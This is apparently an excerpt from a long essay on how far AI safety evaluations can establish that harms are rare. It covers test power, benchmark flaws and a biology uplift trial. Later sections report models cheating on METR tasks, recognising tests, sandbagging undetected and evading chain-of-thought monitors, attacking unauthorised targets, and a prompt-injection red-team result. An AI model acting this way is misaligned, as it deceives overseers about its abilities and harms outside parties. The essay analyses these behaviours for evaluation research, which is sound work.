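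A test's power is the probability that it detects something that is really there. Here, the company wants to detect that the model is harmless, and a power of one third is poor. The company needs about 200 volunteers per group to raise the power to 80%. If the model really helps by five points, which the company considers acceptable, it needs about 860 per group, because five points is closer to ten than zero is and therefore harder to distinguish from it.

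When a small trial finds no significant difference, researchers often report that there was no effect. The University of Oxford describes a method, two one-sided tests, that distinguishes negligible effects from inconclusive results. Drug regulators use it, but many other fields rarely do. The biology company needs only one of the two tests, because it isn't concerned about the model making its volunteers worse at growing viruses.

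### Claiming that a dangerous ability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, listed on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) applies the same reasoning to dangerous abilities. It starts by assuming that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at least as often as some safety threshold. The developer can say the ability is absent only if the test results would be unlikely enough under that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a small evaluation makes that burden harder to meet.

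They also derive power curves, which give the chance of reaching the verdict "absent" at each possible true rate. For example, a test with a threshold p0 of 1 in 1,000 might require 3,000 trials with no success. A model that succeeds 1 time in 10,000 passes this test 74% of the time. A model that succeeds 1 time in 2,000 is also below the threshold, but it passes only 22% of the time. A developer who wants that model to pass 80% of the time needs about 19,500 trials and a rule that allows up to twelve successes. A test that allows no successes therefore needs fewer trials, but it can reject most models that meet the standard.

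Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were too small for the thresholds implied by the policy claims attached to them. These evaluations would probably have given an unclear answer whether or not the models had the dangerous abilities.

"Absent" also means only that the model succeeds less often than p0 when the testers use a particular method. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves a model can do at least that much, but nobody can tell from the results how much more it could do. More trials with the same weak instructions would only measure more precisely how often those instructions fail.

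### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, audited eight widely used test suites for AI models, each with 250 to 2,100 questions. The audit again uses (1 − p)^n, the chance that a model with a harmful-answer rate of p would give no harmful answers to n questions. The table gives this chance for each suite.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
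|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Most of the suites are large enough to detect common harms. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of missing it below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have more than that. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer needs 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites contains. Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the harm rate of one. If a new model halved a 1% harm rate, every suite would have less than a 60% chance of detecting the improvement, and a developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance.

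Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change a regulator's mind. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, it should want the odds to shift by a factor of 100 before approving release. That takes about 9,200 clean prompts, or 92,000 if the two possible rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000.

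Kaur argues against dismissing benchmarks altogether, and points out that for a common harm, a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one. The comparison is a little misleading because both results can support the same conclusion. In Kaur's example, the model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and the testers use 520 prompts. They would expect about five harmful answers at the higher rate, so finding just one also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than finding none, as Kaur's formula implies.

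The audit has other limits. Kaur looked only at the size of each suite and assumed the harm rates. The largest suite, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice quiz, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, so neither directly counts harmful answers. Kaur also assumes that developers cannot afford more than 100,000 trials per harm, which seems reasonable when experts grade the answers but low when software does. Even with these limits, a suite of 520 prompts is too small to show whether a harm rate is as low as 1 in 10,000. A clean result supports only an upper bound of about 1 in 174, and Kaur thinks developers should publish that number instead of saying that they saw no harmful outputs.

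Most developers do not publish enough for readers to work out how much a clean test result proves. Kaur took a preliminary look at nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one measurement for which the developer gave both the exact number of harmful results and the exact number of trials.

### Better testers instead of more prompts

A test by a skilled attacker can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team of testers breaks into nine out of ten models that have a planted weakness, and wrongly reports a weakness in only one out of ten sound models. If the team finds no weakness in a new model, that result is nine times as likely for a sound model as for a weak one. Kaur calculates that testing with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

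The strength of a clean result depends on both rates. A team that raises the alarm on 90% of weak models seems impressive, but if it also raises the alarm on 85% of sound ones, five failed campaigns by that team are weaker evidence that a model is sound than one by the first team. Developers could easily measure the detection rate because they often build models with a known weakness or ability, yet Kaur finds that almost none of them publish it. The false-alarm rate is harder to estimate because the developer needs a model it knows is acceptable.

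*CleanScore* (2026) presents a method for auditing benchmarks. To measure the audit's power, the researchers planted an advantage of known size in the data and ran 4,000 simulated audits for each setting. They found that their rule for declaring a problem was "a strict filter against false claims and a weak detector". A clean result could rule out only very large advantages, so they registered a larger audit.

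Testers must also count each campaign as a single trial. If an expert sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, a developer that counts them as 100 trials overstates its evidence a hundredfold. For a second trial, somebody has to start again without knowing what happened in the first.

### Stopping when the results look good

The formulas assume that testers decide in advance when to stop. Suppose the email company wants 3,000 clean tests in a row, and the company restarts the count after each failure without changing the agent. An agent that fails 1 time in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing on each attempt. After 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed, and if the company keeps going, it will certainly pass. Testers make a less obvious version of the same mistake when they watch a running result and stop when it looks good.

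An anytime-valid test lets testers check the results whenever they like. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company could keep a score that compares that rate with a lower one, such as 1 in 2,000. The score starts at 1. Each failure halves it, and each clean test multiplies it by about 1.0005, because a clean test is slightly more likely at the lower rate. The company stops and claims success if the score reaches 20. For an agent that fails 1 time in 1,000 or more, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks.

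With no failures, the score reaches 20 after about 6,000 tests, and each failure adds about 1,400 more tests. The 6,000 tests are twice as many as the rule of three requires, but the company doesn't have to start again after a failure. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential procedure that uses a similar ratio, with a second limit at which the testers abandon the claim. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test when the ability really is absent.

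*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends this to auditors who also choose what to test next based on earlier results. Practitioners often use only 10 to 50 hand-picked cases. Even if an auditor drew 50 cases at random and found no failures, this would only put an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate, and hand-picked cases cannot support any claim about the average failure rate.

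Zhou and colleagues therefore test two other claims. One is that the system meets a minimum standard on every group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the total. The other is that the auditor's search method will eventually find a group where the system falls below that standard. The auditor bets against one group after another, and if the winnings reach 20 times the stake, the system fails and the audit can end early. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass until the auditor has run an agreed number of trials.

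In one experiment, researchers made a system worse at advanced chemistry questions. An auditor who knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 answers to prove the fault, but auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed it and recorded a pass. That pass was statistically correct, because the system had passed that particular audit, but a reader could easily mistake it for proof that the system was sound. In another experiment, an auditor checked a system that reads clinical notes. The system's agreement with human readers ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the topic, and the auditor learned to concentrate on the weak topics. Both experiments involved large faults in common types of input. To find a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 inputs, an auditor without a good idea of where to look would need far more than 25 answers.

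### What breaks the formulas

All these calculations treat trials as independent, but testers usually write a few templates and vary the wording. If an agent resists one fake invoice, it will probably resist 24 reworded versions of it. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ measures how similarly the system responds to them. With 25 variants per template, the divisor is 3.4 even if ρ is only 0.1. The company's 3,000 clean tests then count as fewer than 900 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 300.

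Sampling several answers to each prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's report that its old Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that could cause harm, but not the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

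Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, reports that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a perfect record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with some failures. A possible explanation is that a perfect record may mean the tests all resemble one another, whereas scattered failures suggest that the tests are more varied.

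The formulas also no longer apply after the model is changed, because the earlier clean trials were run on the old version. Some of that evidence may carry over if the change is small, but a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one.

Attackers cause the most serious problem because they do not choose inputs at random. Suppose 1 hostile message in 10,000 defeats the agent. An attacker who can send 10,000 varied messages has about a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then send it to every customer. The failure rate in the company's random tests was accurate, but it did not measure how much effort an attack takes. To measure that, the company needs capable attackers to run repeated campaigns with a stated budget, and it should count each campaign as one trial. Even without attackers, the bound applies only to inputs like those in the test, which may not resemble real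 use (see the next section).

### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Software engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before AI developers did. A well-known requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this goal reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But they argued that testing could not show that complex software met it.

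They asked what somebody with no prior opinion should believe after software has run for a time t0 without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t0/(t0 + t), which is one half when t equals t0. A thousand hours without a failure give only an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. For the email agent, 30,000 clean tests would give an even chance of completing the next 30,000 tasks without a failure, and its 500 customers generate that many tasks in a day and a half.

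Somebody who already has strong grounds for confidence can conclude more from a clean test, but most of their confidence then comes from those earlier grounds. Littlewood and Strigini describe a person who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe the system has that chance before testing begins. Salako and Zhao add that where failures may be correlated, testing is futile without enough initial confidence, because even good results will eventually reduce that confidence.

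Fixing the faults that testing finds improves software by less and less, because common faults appear first and each later one takes longer to find. In one command and control system, increasing testing more than elevenfold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

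### Other evidence, layers and limited exposure

Littlewood and Strigini found that knowing who built a system, by what method, and how earlier versions behaved adds less to test results than people hope. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last five models were safe would have a six in seven chance of the next one being safe, and only if it is similar to the old ones. Mathematical proofs can give stronger evidence, but they apply to a formal description of the software, which may leave out something important about the real world. Combining several kinds of evidence gives somewhat more confidence, though in their view not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

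Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the argument about twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and thought it still held. Computers had become much cheaper, so engineers could simulate far more tests. The main doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that judges the results were correct. AI developers who use one model to grade another face the same doubt. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, the true upper bound is twice what the rule of three gives.

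Some engineers reject such numbers and insist on good engineering practice instead, because they think the numbers are impossible to establish for design faults and make it easy to deceive oneself. Littlewood and Strigini answer that nobody can decide which practices are good without asking how often the resulting systems fail. They also deny having set a universal limit, although other authors often credit them with one of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. What testing can prove depends on the system and the money available. They would now put more emphasis on how confident people should be in a claim, and on evidence that a simple component has no faults at all. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) continues in this direction by calculating the most pessimistic forecast from a range of reasonable starting beliefs. Nobody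 can inspect large AI models the way engineers inspect a short program, so it is not clear where strong starting beliefs about them would come from.

It is more practical to avoid needing such a reliable component. British guidance for nuclear power did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms. A developer could likewise put a filter behind a model. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests and the filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, the two together fail once in a million requests if their failures are unrelated, but often they are related. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote the same program and the versions failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. If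 the filter misses one in ten of the dangerous answers that get past the model's training, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000. The developer therefore has to test the filter on requests that have already drawn dangerous answers from the model.

The remaining response is to limit exposure. A fault that occurs once in a million uses would cause 100 failures a day at 100 million daily uses, but only about one every 50 days among the email company's 500 customers, who generate 20,000 tasks a day. Those tasks also add to the evidence, as long as the company can recognise a failure when it happens. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar suggestion in 2011, writing that some systems could enter service under less strict requirements. They considered this a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which people should make openly instead of overstating what the tests can prove.

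## Whether the test measures what matters in use

The email company's agent could pass 30,000 tests and the company could still misjudge it, because the messages its customers receive may not resemble the ones its testers wrote. Running more trials does not improve construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. It would have passed any number of tests on levels like those, but it failed when somebody moved the coin.

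Validity also depends on what people conclude from a score. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, distinguishes a criterion, which testers can measure directly, from a construct, which they cannot. Arithmetic accuracy is a criterion and intelligence is a construct, so a high arithmetic score is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent. Many safety claims concern constructs. For example, nobody can directly measure whether an agent respects its operator's limits in general, so developers infer it from the agent's behavior in a few situations.

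### Faulty questions and remembered answers

Sometimes a test's questions are wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct fixes that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked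 for features that the description had left out.

The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve them fairly, a model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. A model could still score higher if test material had leaked into its training data, which is called contamination. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

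OpenAI therefore recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too, later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. In some of the broken tasks, the hidden tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The best models' scores on this set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten of those 80.3 points must have come from broken tasks. Copying may explain some of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because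 some models took solutions from the projects' own change histories.

Private questions written by specialists can be faulty too. Expert mathematicians write and vet the problems in FrontierMath, and Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, keeps nearly all of them secret. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later the group released a new version, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the share with errors as 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Correcting the errors raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from the news digest Backlist.

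When a test measures a dangerous ability, an overly strict one makes a dangerous model look harmless, while a lax or leaked one leads to safeguards that the model may not need yet. OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework and acknowledges that flawed benchmarks can distort a safety case. When its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, OpenAI worried that test material had leaked into the training data and built another version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is hard to explain by memorization.

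### Three scores for one model

Even with sound questions, testers have to decide what counts as success. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

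METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheats, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours but leaves no data on several of the longest tasks, so the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

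Which number is most useful depends on what the test is meant to measure. To measure how much honest work Sol will do, it makes sense to count cheating as failure. That number may understate what Sol is able to do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have managed without it. The highest number includes days of work that Sol skipped. But if the concern is an agent that pursues a forbidden goal by any available route, finding shortcuts is part of the ability being measured.

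METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion seems reasonable, but in Mayo's terms it is probable rather than well tested. A trend is also least informative about models that depart from it, and thresholds are meant to catch those models.

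### When a low score reflects little effort

Weak elicitation can make a capable model fail a test. Testers may write poor instructions or give the model too few tools, too little time or too few attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in documents and web pages could hijack Astra, and reported the result as a function of effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds within 15 attempts as 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. These estimates mean little without the number of attempts, since a more persistent attacker would probably do better.

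Outside testers often have very little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had agreed on five business days to test Astra before its release. It got four, and narrowed its assessment to fit. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio's results are evidence about what skilled people can get out of Astra in four days, but a patient attacker may have months.

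A report on a dangerous ability should let readers judge how hard the testers tried to draw it out. It should identify the version of the model and any safeguards that were switched off, and list the instructions and tools the model was given and the limits on its computing, time and attempts. It should also say how many hours experts spent improving the setup, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped. If scores were still rising, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

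Epoch AI publishes much of its test setup for FrontierMath, including the full instructions. The model can run Python code, each run stops after 30 seconds, and the session ends at one million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Readers can therefore see that a model that needed a ten-minute calculation would fail because of the time limit alone. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first reproduced the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 to check that its own setup worked. A better setup might still have produced a higher score.

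### A trial in a real laboratory

By early 2025 models were beating biologists at written questions. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting problems in their own specialities, according to a METR article (2026) by one of the people behind a trial of what such scores mean in practice. For that trial, which resembles the one the imaginary biology company planned, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. As they report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

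Over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, the volunteers worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three, a difference well within chance. The models' users did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, there were 21 that the models' users reached more often than the other group did.

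So few people finished that the main comparison had little statistical power. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They then combined the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could modestly lower the success rate or more than double it. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding.

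The result also shows a weakness in the imaginary company's ten-point rule. By a rough calculation, the trial's main outcome rules out an increase of more than about seven percentage points, so the company's model would have passed. But when only about 6% of people succeed unaided, an increase of seven points would double the number who succeed. A limit in percentage points has to be set against a realistic baseline, and experts disagreed widely about the baseline before this trial.

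The trial measured the models' ability and the volunteers' skill at using it together. Four in ten of those with access to the models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing cell culture might have helped. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If the threat is an untrained person working alone, the test should include clumsy use of the model. The trial probably understates the help available to an experienced team or to someone with better tools built on top of the model.

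The trial provides no direct evidence about the models of 2026. The newest models it included, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived after it had started, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and simplified some of the work. The article published by METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that developers can run on each new model. The first trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark.

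### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, just as people drive more carefully when they see a police car. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models to stop taking covert actions, meaning secretly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. OpenAI reports that the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in a smaller model. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) cautions that the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicates these results. Part of the improvement may have occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested.

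The same research included early and late versions of a larger model from one experimental training run. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains that signs of test recognition in the model's written reasoning rose from 2% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one. This single run shows that recognition can increase during training, but not how fast it usually does. In March 2026, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reported that recognition had already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

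Newer measurements are higher than the 2025 figures, but they come from different tests and so do not form a trend with them. When Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort the figure was 50.6%. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' ordinary coding work, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for the older Sol. Given how often Astra mentioned a possible test, and with only three days of testing, Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

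Testers can tell that a model recognises a test mostly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information and it has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. But the measured rates of test recognition include only what a model writes down. If the next model mentions tests less often, testers will not be able to tell from that rate alone whether it recognises fewer of them.

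METR had described a similar problem in its June report on Sol. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A test is not severe if a well-behaved model and one that is good at hiding its misbehaviour would both pass it. METR thinks telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.

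### Applying the Stanford check to Astra

The Stanford guide reduces this to three questions: what exactly the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions. Companies cite GPQA scores as evidence of general reasoning ability, but a good score shows only that a model can answer questions of that kind.

OpenAI calls Astra "our most aligned model" on its launch page and tells customers they can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. It supports this with a test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

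For this test, according to the system card, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in services that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on those services in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. In simulated office work, the share of tasks with a harmful or unauthorised outcome was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra, or 8.0% and 3.0% when the models were told when to ask for approval. OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

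This evidence supports the narrow claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol fairly well. Astra did better on several tests of different designs, some of which OpenAI built after it had finished training Astra. When OpenAI excluded coding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The simulated work was not perfectly realistic, though. An AI judge asked to pick the real record from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

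The evidence does not support the broader conclusion that Astra stays within its limits. The same system card includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra therefore failed 0% of the time on one test and 12% on another test of roughly the same behavior, and clearer instructions prevented nearly all of the failures, so neither percentage is a general measure of how well Astra respects limits.

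The institute adds that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies the environment as simulated, the 12% figure overstates the danger. However, models from other developers have wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

OpenAI warns of the main limit in the system card, where it writes that a zero rate on the planted services "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary". It expanded its discussion of such limits six days after the release. A customer who sees only the 0% could easily overestimate what it shows.

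### Are flawed tests still worth running?

Evaluators acknowledge that their results may not apply well outside the test. In the NPR report, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very hard to ensure that results are informative beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford and one of the Stanford guide's authors, thinks people don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Each step from a single model to a complete product, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation.

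Mallen nevertheless finds some results very meaningful. He believes there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not doing it to pursue a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce likewise counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. On this view, a flawed test is worth running because it finds faults that developers can fix.

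A test that doesn't measure how a model will behave in use can still reveal faults worth correcting, provided somebody confirms them. METR failed to get a usable time horizon for Sol but established that it cheats a great deal. OpenAI can work on Astra's attacks on outside software without knowing how often they would happen in real use. FrontierMath put models in roughly the right order even though 42% of its problems had errors. But somebody has to check the failures, because most of the SWE-bench Verified failures that OpenAI's engineers examined involved a flawed problem.

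A developer can reasonably delay a launch because of a fault found by a poor test, but passing that test after the fault has been fixed is a much weaker reason to launch. If a model is trained until it passes a test it used to fail, it may have learned to behave well or only to recognise the test, and a new test is needed to tell which. A decision to release also rests mainly on failures that did not appear, which cannot be inspected as real ones can. Before treating a clean result as a reason to launch, the developer needs evidence that the test predicts behaviour in use, for example from comparing the same test's predictions for earlier models with what their users experienced.

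## Harms that cannot be undone

Comparing a test's predictions with what users later experience is useful only if people can bear the consequences when some predictions are wrong. In the email company's case, the consequences were bearable. Nobody could make strangers forget the messages they had read, but the company noticed the damage while it was small and stopped it. Learning from failure is acceptable when people can bear the failure, notice it, and stop it before it grows. If one failure could be both permanent and very large, developers need the evidence before they expose people to the system. It is hard to decide which systems could fail like that and how long a delay the evidence justifies.

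### Trial without error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended learning by failure in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor. He attacked the rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm, a test he thought the steam engine would never have passed. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones are safer because people have found and fixed the early faults. A society that forbids the first model therefore never gets the safer later ones.

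He also thought that proving the absence of harm was extremely expensive, because it means ruling out one hypothetical danger after another. The statistics of rare failures support this view. Small firms struggle to pay for such proof, so a few large organisations take over, and their mistakes affect more people. Money spent on this proof is also unavailable for dealing with dangers that nobody foresaw.

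Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. He wanted to balance them by guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they appear. For energy, he favored using many sources, and would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry. A year earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that anticipation has to come first when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. In that case, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

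His disagreement with more cautious writers is therefore mostly about how common such cases are. The steam engine is a favourable example for him, because an exploding boiler killed only the people nearby and other engineers could go on to build a better one. He expected nuclear power to lose out to its competitors if it proved more dangerous. That reasoning holds when buyers suffer the harm themselves, but most victims of a virus made with a model's help would not have been the model's customers.

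### Precaution and the burden of proof

The opposing view is usually called the precautionary principle, and it has a weak and a strong version. Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* gives the weak version, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1998 *Wingspread Declaration*, issued by a group of scientists, officials and activists, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

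In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version of the principle as a truism. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak signs of harm justify more research, stronger ones public disclosure, and still stronger ones regulation. He rejects the strong version because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Requiring long trials of new drugs protects people from bad drugs, but also withholds good ones from patients who need them now. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more burning of coal. The people harmed by delay are harder to identify than the victims of an accident.

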